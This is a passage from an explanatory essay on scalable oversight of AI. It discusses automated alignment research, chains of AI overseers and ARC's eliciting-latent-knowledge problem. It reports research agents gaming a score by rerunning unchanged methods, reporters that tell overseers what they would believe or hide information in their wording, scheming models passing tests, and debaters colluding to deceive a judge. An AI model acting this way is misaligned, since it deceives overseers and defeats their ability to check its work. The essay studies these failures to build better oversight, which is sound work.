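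In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the agents also had a server that returned the PGR of every idea they tried. Overseers of a superhuman model would lack this feedback, because calculating a PGR requires correct answers to compare against. On tasks that people can't judge, developers would have to trust that a method that had worked elsewhere still worked.

### AI systems that repair alignment failures

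Many alignment problems have public tests, so AI agents can work on them without an expert judging each result. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduced several failures, including flattery and political bias, with little human help. A larger study followed in August.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to work on, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and obedience to instructions hidden in data. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and could not copy a stronger model. The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five safety tests at once, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed its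 mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Each method's score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap it closed on each test, to discourage the agents from specializing in one test. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third averages 53% but scores zero.

The leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

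For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the people.

However, Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. They also warn that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would typically put the best score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The study shows that agents can find useful methods quickly, but not how they would compare with people who had the same chance to experiment.

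A monitor and a follow-up review confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by rerunning an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts, but they point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The experiment most relevant to oversight used a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

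That result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet had optimized for the same kind of audit the researchers used to measure success, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. The two models were also very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. A chain of overseers would depend on such small gaps, but people would still have to keep finding tests for failures nobody has seen yet.

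### What the overseer as a whole must understand

All the schemes that strengthen the judge change what the third requirement means for people. No human has to understand all of a model's work, but the people and AI systems overseeing it must together understand enough to score it correctly. In the debate about the program, the person knows which version of the library is installed, and the debaters know why that matters. Weak-to-strong generalization requires less understanding from the overseer and relies on the trained model to supply the rest.

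In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic hopes that whenever people rely on an answer, a human will end up fully understanding why it is correct. This would be much safer than relying on a model's word. But if some correct answers have no explanation a person can follow, the scheme can't use those answers, and it no longer meets the third requirement.

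| Scheme | Does it survive a far better optimizer? | Does its share of total cost shrink? | Does its signal stay correct when no human can follow the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Only if each generation catches the next one's errors | For human work, probably; the helpers' computation may keep pace | Only if the helpers check everything that matters |
| Amplification | Only if hard questions divide and errors don't build up | For human work, probably; the copies' computation may keep pace | Only if the divided work adds up to a correct answer |
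| Debate | Under ideal play, yes; in practice, hidden flaws are a problem | Perhaps: the judge sees one branch, but the debaters' work can grow very fast | Only for arguments whose parts the debaters can answer and whose conclusion is stable |
| Feedback from principles | No: the judge's mistakes remain in the reward | For human work, yes; computation roughly keeps pace | Only where the AI judge applies the principles correctly |
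| Weak-to-strong generalization | Unknown: a better learner may also copy the teacher's mistakes better | Probably: weak labels are cheap | Only if the strong model generalizes as intended |

### Trusting the assistants

One objection is that these schemes only shift the need for trust from the new model to the AI systems that help people judge it. If one of those systems is wrong or dishonest, the people relying on it may have no way to tell.

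The usual reply is that an already trusted predecessor has checked each helper, so nobody has to trust it blindly. People check the first system themselves, that system helps them check the second, and so on. Leike and colleagues compare this to proof by induction, in which a statement holds for every number if it holds for the first and each case guarantees the next. They limit the comparison to cases where errors stay bounded and reward modelling produces aligned agents.

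This is a good reply to the claim that the chain has no foundation, since people can test the first system fairly well. But even an honest system may miss something and approve a dangerous successor, which would then help to check the next model. The undetected errors that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns about could pass down the chain in this way.

The paper focuses particularly on correlated errors. Suppose people think a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective, and it passes ten tests. A safe model would always pass, while a scheming model would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every scheming model pass, it falls only to about 9%. AI helpers with the same weights and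 training data are likely to share such flaws, and adding more tests with the same flaw barely helps.

Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove this problem, because somebody still has to judge how much a given experiment shows about a new model, and experts disagree about this. The paper also argues that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all lack a satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

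Debate has a further defence, because each debater gains by exposing the other. This helps with careless mistakes and lies that the opponent can detect. It would help much less if both debaters had the same blind spot or cooperated to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues left such cooperation out of their experiments.

For now, the reply is more convincing as a plan for small steps than as a guarantee for a long chain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes an exercise in which one team asks an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Developers can use this exercise to test how far the reply holds. The errors the second team misses would show where the chain is weakest, if real errors resemble the planted ones.

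## Can all three requirements be met at once?

No existing scheme meets all three requirements. It is much easier to meet two by giving up the third.

### Meeting two of the three

A developer can give up scalability and judge a system only by results that people can check, such as the SmartVault's footage of its diamond. This costs little, and nobody has to follow the system's plans, but it fails once the system can find a plan that fools every camera. Suppose one plan in a thousand fools any given camera, independently of the others. Then one in 10¹⁵ fools all five cameras in the room, and each extra camera makes such a plan a thousand times rarer. Adding cameras delays the failure, but a powerful enough search will still find a plan that fools them all.

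A developer who gives up competitiveness can restrict the system to concepts that people share. People could then check its reasoning however capable it became. But the system couldn't use any idea that people lack, such as a way of protecting the vault that relies on an effect no physicist has described. This restriction meets the third requirement only by preventing opaque reasoning.

Another version lets the model reason in any way but trains it to predict what people would expect to happen, instead of what will happen. People don't need to understand its internals, and it gains nothing from a trick that people couldn't foresee. But the system will also reject a medicine that works if people expect it to fail. Both versions make the system less capable, and spending more money doesn't restore the lost capability. A scheme that worked for systems of any capability would be major progress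 even if it were very expensive, but researchers at ARC knew of none when they published the SmartVault example.

A developer who accepts that humans must understand the model can have people read its reasoning. This would meet the other two requirements, scalability and competitiveness, if the most capable models did all their important thinking in text that people can follow. If opaque reasoning turns out to be more efficient, the developer can't meet both. Banning it would give up competitiveness because the model would be less capable, and allowing it would give up scalability because people could read only whatever text remains.

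### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues want a scheme that gives up nothing. They want the SmartVault's reporter to be a direct translator, which passes on the predictor's conclusions, and not a human simulator, which gives the answers a person would believe. They treat the search for a method as a game:

1. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. A breaker describes a possible world where the method might fail, including how the predictor and the people in it think.
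3. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's world is impossible, or that training would produce the honest reporter after all.

If the builder fails at the last step, researchers reject the proposal, even if the breaker's scenario is very unlikely. The rule is harsh, but researchers can test many proposals on paper in the time it would take to test one by experiment.

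One proposal that takes few resources is to have a person operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer might check numbers 12, 17 and 90, find nothing wrong and call the diamond safe. A reporter that imitated this observer would get the answer wrong, so training would discourage it. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter answers every training question correctly, but it still misses an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

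### Teaching people what the AI system knows

The builder can try to teach people the missing physics. AI assistants could run experiments, develop theories and explain them, so that the vault's operator can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, which methods such as debate try to ensure. The breaker still wins, because teaching people may take so much more computation than gradient descent that the budget runs out before they learn enough.

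Suppose the predictor uses 1,000 facts that matter to the vault's security, and the budget lets people learn 950 of them. A reporter that simulates these people makes no mistakes on the cases they can label, but it can miss attacks that depend on the other 50 facts. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), people could probably learn the rest with enough time or help, but not within the budget. This counterexample therefore depends on the requirement that a scheme cost little. The builder could answer it by showing that groups of people can learn, on a similar budget, anything gradient descent can, but nobody has shown that.

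Christiano and colleagues then consider a method called imitative generalization, which would let people benefit from gradient descent's efficiency. A computer searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. People adopt the new picture, use it to operate the vault, and label what happens. The search uses about as much computation as training the predictor, so the amount of computation is no longer the obstacle.

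But the best model of the world may not include the concept of a diamond. It might describe the vault in terms for which people have no words. People who adopted it could predict exactly what the camera would show without being able to say whether the diamond was still there.

People could study the new picture and look for the diamond in it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who simulate our universe giving us the simulation's program and a way to watch ourselves in it. We might find familiar objects in the program within a few years, even if discovering it ourselves might have taken tens of thousands. The builder still has to explain how people would recognise the correct match between the program and their own concepts. If they accept any match that gives plausible answers, they may end up with the human simulator again.

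A commenter on ARC's announcement suggested preventing the mismatch by forcing the predictor to use human concepts. During training, developers would reward it for having internals that people found easy to interpret, such as recognisable units for diamonds, robbers and sensors. Another commenter replied that the most accurate predictor might be impossible to interpret, in which case a developer who didn't impose this restriction would have the better system.

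The proposal might also fail to make models comprehensible. If developers reward units that look interesting, they may get units that look interesting but have nothing to do with the model's predictions. The proposal is also competitive only if, for every incomprehensible model, there is a comprehensible one that performs just as well. Whether this is true is the main point of disagreement about the approach, and there is no general argument for it yet.

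### Penalties on the reporter

The builder can also leave the predictor unchanged and penalize reporters that look like human simulators. A penalty on complexity might favour a direct translator, because it needs only a way to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, while a human simulator has to contain a model of how people think.

However, the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of a person stays the same size. If simulating a person takes 10 billion parameters and the dictionary needs one parameter for every hundred in the predictor, the penalty favours the honest reporter until the predictor reaches a trillion parameters, and the dishonest reporter beyond that size. A developer would therefore see the method work on every smaller model before it failed.

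Christiano and colleagues accept that this might happen later in practice than in their tidy examples. They offer a caricature in which a method works on simple predictors of up to a billion parameters and on messier, realistic ones of up to a trillion. That delay could matter a great deal to a developer who needs a scheme to last only a few generations of models, but it doesn't make the scheme scalable.

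A penalty on computation looks more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator might be able to look up the answer, while a simulator has to infer it from the footage as a person would. This advantage could last, because a larger predictor has done more of the work in advance. The breaker replies that a simulator may not need much reasoning to match the translator's answers in training. Problems that are too hard for both, such as reading a well-encrypted message, give the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues find this reply less conclusive than the earlier ones, because someone might still design training questions that are hard to answer by simulation but easy by translation.

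The contest produced 197 proposals, and ARC awarded $274,000 in prizes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of them into families and gives counterexamples, including these:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the honest reporter | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Only the translator distinguishes a real diamond from a fake that looks identical on camera | The reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the footage |
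| Reward answers that help another AI system | Honest answers contain useful information | The reporter hides information in its wording, or in answers about things nobody can check |
| Require similar answers in similar situations | The simulator suddenly changes its answer when a theft becomes too quick for the camera | The predictor may store facts as sentences, so that adding the word "not" is a small change with a large effect |
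| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The reporter has less information about what a person would believe | The compressor simulates a person itself and keeps only what that person would believe |

The breaker had to make additional pessimistic assumptions to defeat some of these proposals. One was that the dishonest compressor could do its job with a feasible amount of computation, which ARC isn't sure is true. The proposals still failed the test, but defeating them now requires a more specific kind of world.

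### Which costs are acceptable

Some of these remedies might work if developers accepted a weaker system. Christiano and colleagues reject that tradeoff because they want to remove the economic incentive to take risks, even if AI systems quickly develop models of the world that are extremely useful but that humans can't understand.

A commenter on ARC's announcement thought this was inconsistent. They argued that if the human simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator, any penalty that makes training choose the translator also adds overhead. They asked why it is better to push the reporter towards slow, complicated translation than to push the predictor towards familiar concepts.

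The reply was that the penalty and the restriction affect different parts of the system. Training the reporter might cost about 10% as much as training the predictor. If a penalty doubled the reporter's training cost, the total would rise from 110% to 120% of the predictor's cost, an increase of about 9%. Restricting the predictor, however, could keep it from using the concepts that make its reasoning efficient, and nobody can say in advance how much capability it would lose.

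This is a good reply if the reporter continues to need little computation, but ARC's own list of difficult cases makes that uncertain. It includes a predictor so large and tangled that answering a single question requires consulting a constant fraction of it. If each question takes 5% as much computation as running the predictor, 20 questions take as much as running it once. A developer might be able to supply that much computation, but the amount would grow in proportion to the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues would ideally like it to grow more slowly.

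### Claimed impossibility results

Many proposals have failed, but that doesn't prove that no scheme can meet all three requirements. Some researchers have claimed more general limits on alignment, although they don't use these same requirements.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) calculates how many messages a person and an AI system need to exchange before they agree. A task can be in any of *D* states, and each state has a value between 0 and 1. The person and the AI start with different beliefs about the state and take turns sending messages. They agree when their estimates of the value are within ε of each other with a probability above 1 − δ. The main theorem assumes that both are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, cooperate, and send messages without noise. It also assumes that each knows which states the other could initially tell apart.

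For one task and two agents, Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most roughly proportional to

*D* + 1/(ε²δ²).

If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But a task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, and one described by 60 has about 10¹⁸, so *D* quickly dominates. An earlier result by Scott Aaronson shows that agents who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 in this example, however many states there are.

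Nayebi's formula is an upper bound, so it shows that this many messages are enough but not that they are necessary. Proving impossibility requires a lower bound, which Nayebi reports for cases with exponentially many tasks or agents. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face further exponential slowdowns.

Most of the idealizations make agreement easier than it would be in practice, so a lower bound that holds even under them is a serious warning. But the result concerns agreement with the predictor on every task, which is more than many overseers need. The diamond's owner, for example, only needs a correct answer to one question. A model trained on human writing may also start with beliefs much closer to people's than the theorem assumes. Nayebi looks for conditions that make agreement more feasible, including ways to avoid the explosion in the number of states.

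Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim that RLHF faces a trilemma, in which a system cannot meet three requirements at once. It must represent the values of a diverse population to within an error of ε, need data and computation that grow no faster than a polynomial, and remain acceptable under all but a fraction δ of possible disturbances. For a global population, they claim that getting ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001 requires a number of operations that grows as 2^*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. With 50 dimensions, 2^*d* is about 10¹⁵.

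The trilemma's tractability condition resembles competitiveness, and its robustness condition resembles the security Christiano asked for in 2017. None of its conditions concerns whether people understand the model. So even if the trilemma holds, it doesn't show that the three requirements for a scalable alignment scheme conflict.

The argument itself also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues' definition of representativeness requires only an accurate estimate of how much the population values a policy on average. For a single policy valued between 0 and 1, a random sample of 10,000 people would usually estimate this to within 0.01, whether the population was a million or eight billion. Estimating it for every possible policy is harder, but the definition doesn't require that. The definition also permits a policy that most people like and a minority hates. The more serious problem with current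 practice is that developers don't ask a random sample of the world, which Sahoo and colleagues also criticise.

Sahoo and colleagues define robustness to allow a small fraction of failures, but their argument for intractability assumes that developers optimize against the single worst disturbance, which can be much harder. The work required also need not grow exponentially if contexts have a structure that a learner can exploit. For example, someone's opinion of politeness in emails helps predict their opinion of politeness in letters, so nobody has to ask about every combination separately. Sahoo and colleagues recommend research into structured models that could make the growth polynomial instead.

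*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) draws on results about the limits of verification. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, the question of whether they have a given alignment property is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly every time. The paper also cites a 2026 result by Ayushi Agarwal that a finite number of observations can't generally certify a system's behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

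These results apply to someone who has to verify an arbitrary system. Programmers face similar limits, but they can prove a particular program correct by writing it with the proof in mind. An AI developer can likewise choose how to train a system and what to record during training. Großmann accepts that restricted systems and properties may be easier to verify, and argues only against a general guarantee in open-ended use.

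That leaves much more room for a workable scheme than the title suggests. But Großmann is right that developers can't ignore a failure just because it is rare. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it will fail a thousand times a day. The paper also claims that human values provide no fixed target and that individually aligned systems can cause harm together. Both would remain concerns even if a scheme met all three requirements.

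### Worst cases and likely cases

Like the worst-case theorems, the breaker's counterexamples show that a method could fail but not how often it would. ARC's contest announcement lists nine features of a difficult world, such as a predictor much more complicated than a person's understanding and tampering that no later action can reveal. A proposal had to work even if all nine were present.

A developer could train several reporters by different methods and reject a plan if any of them objected. If five methods each had a 50% chance of producing a dishonest reporter, and those chances were independent, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a predictor strange enough to make one method fail may well make the others fail too. The developer would also reject some good plans because of false alarms. Still, five imperfect methods could be useful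 in practice, even though the breaker can describe a case where each one fails.

How useful they are depends on how real models think. Christiano and colleagues thought that large language models might mostly use the same concepts as people, but also that some of the models' thinking might be quite alien and have no short explanation. No theorem settles this, so researchers have to study actual models.

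### The case for trying anyway

Christiano argues that the strong form of the requirements is worth attempting because nobody has shown it to be impossible. When the SmartVault report appeared in December 2021, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to its problem exists. He and his colleagues also argued that an ambitious goal can make research easier by ruling out many approaches early. It also lets researchers study failures that current models are too weak to show.

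They had at first thought the main difficulty was finding any training objective that scored the direct translator higher than the human simulator. By then, several of their penalties seemed to achieve this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle.

If some case defeats every method, finding it would still be useful. Suppose it depended on the predictor computing what people will believe before it computes what is true. Researchers could then look for that pattern in real models. A clear case would also help developers decide how far to trust methods such as debate, and which subtasks they shouldn't give to a model trained only on the final result.

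Shah pointed out the risk that researchers will find neither a solution nor an obstruction. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress towards one or the other by the end of 2022, but almost five years after their report, ARC is still working on related problems. Christiano now gives ARC a 10% chance of full success in time. This doesn't contradict his earlier estimate of 50%, since a solution can exist without anyone finding it soon enough. Odds like these justify continuing the research, but they are too low for developers to plan on its success.

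### Weaker combinations

Christiano and colleagues think that people who expect alignment to work out in practice usually hope either that it will be easy to get honest answers even from extremely capable systems, or that developers can train only weaker systems and use those to reach a safer position. Under the second hope, a scheme only has to work over a bounded range of capability, rather than scale without limit.

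This works only if systems within the range are good enough to help solve alignment and developers know where the range ends. The complexity penalty, for example, would fail without warning. Developers also have to stop at the limit, even if a larger model would be more profitable.

Sahoo and colleagues propose a similar compromise for robustness, in which developers defend against about a hundred realistic scenarios instead of 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts. That makes testing feasible, but someone has to think of the scenarios that matter.

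Another compromise is to accept a high alignment tax for a limited time. One commenter on ARC's announcement thought that restricting AI systems to human concepts might work in practice if the loss of capability was modest and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous alternative. The commenter compared this to MIRI's visible thoughts project, which aimed to train language models to write out their thinking.

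Such an agreement would be harder to maintain if restricted systems needed much more computation than unrestricted ones. Suppose they needed ten times as much, and the computation available to leading developers grew fivefold each year. Restricted systems would then be about 17 months behind what developers could otherwise build. The agreement would have to cover everyone capable of building the unrestricted systems, and last until researchers found a scheme that needed less computation. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026 meets neither condition.

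Sahoo and colleagues suggest that developers could instead accept a high alignment tax only in areas such as medical diagnosis or autonomous weapons. This reduces the overall tax, but it assumes that the worst failures will happen in those areas. A general-purpose coding agent could do severe harm even if no one had classified its work as critical.

The remaining compromise is to require an overseer made up of people and AI assistants, rather than people alone, to understand the model. This depends on the assistants being honest and on the overseer keeping up with what the model learns, at a cost developers will accept. Christiano and colleagues argue that debate, amplification and imitative generalization would still not guarantee honest answers in the worst case, even if researchers solved every other problem with them. A developer who uses these methods is betting that the gap between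 what the model knows and what its overseer can learn will stay small.

Researchers could test part of that bet by having assisted people and an unrestricted model predict the same events, such as the results of new experiments. If the model's lead grew with each generation, the overseer would be falling behind, even if nobody had yet caught the model answering dishonestly.
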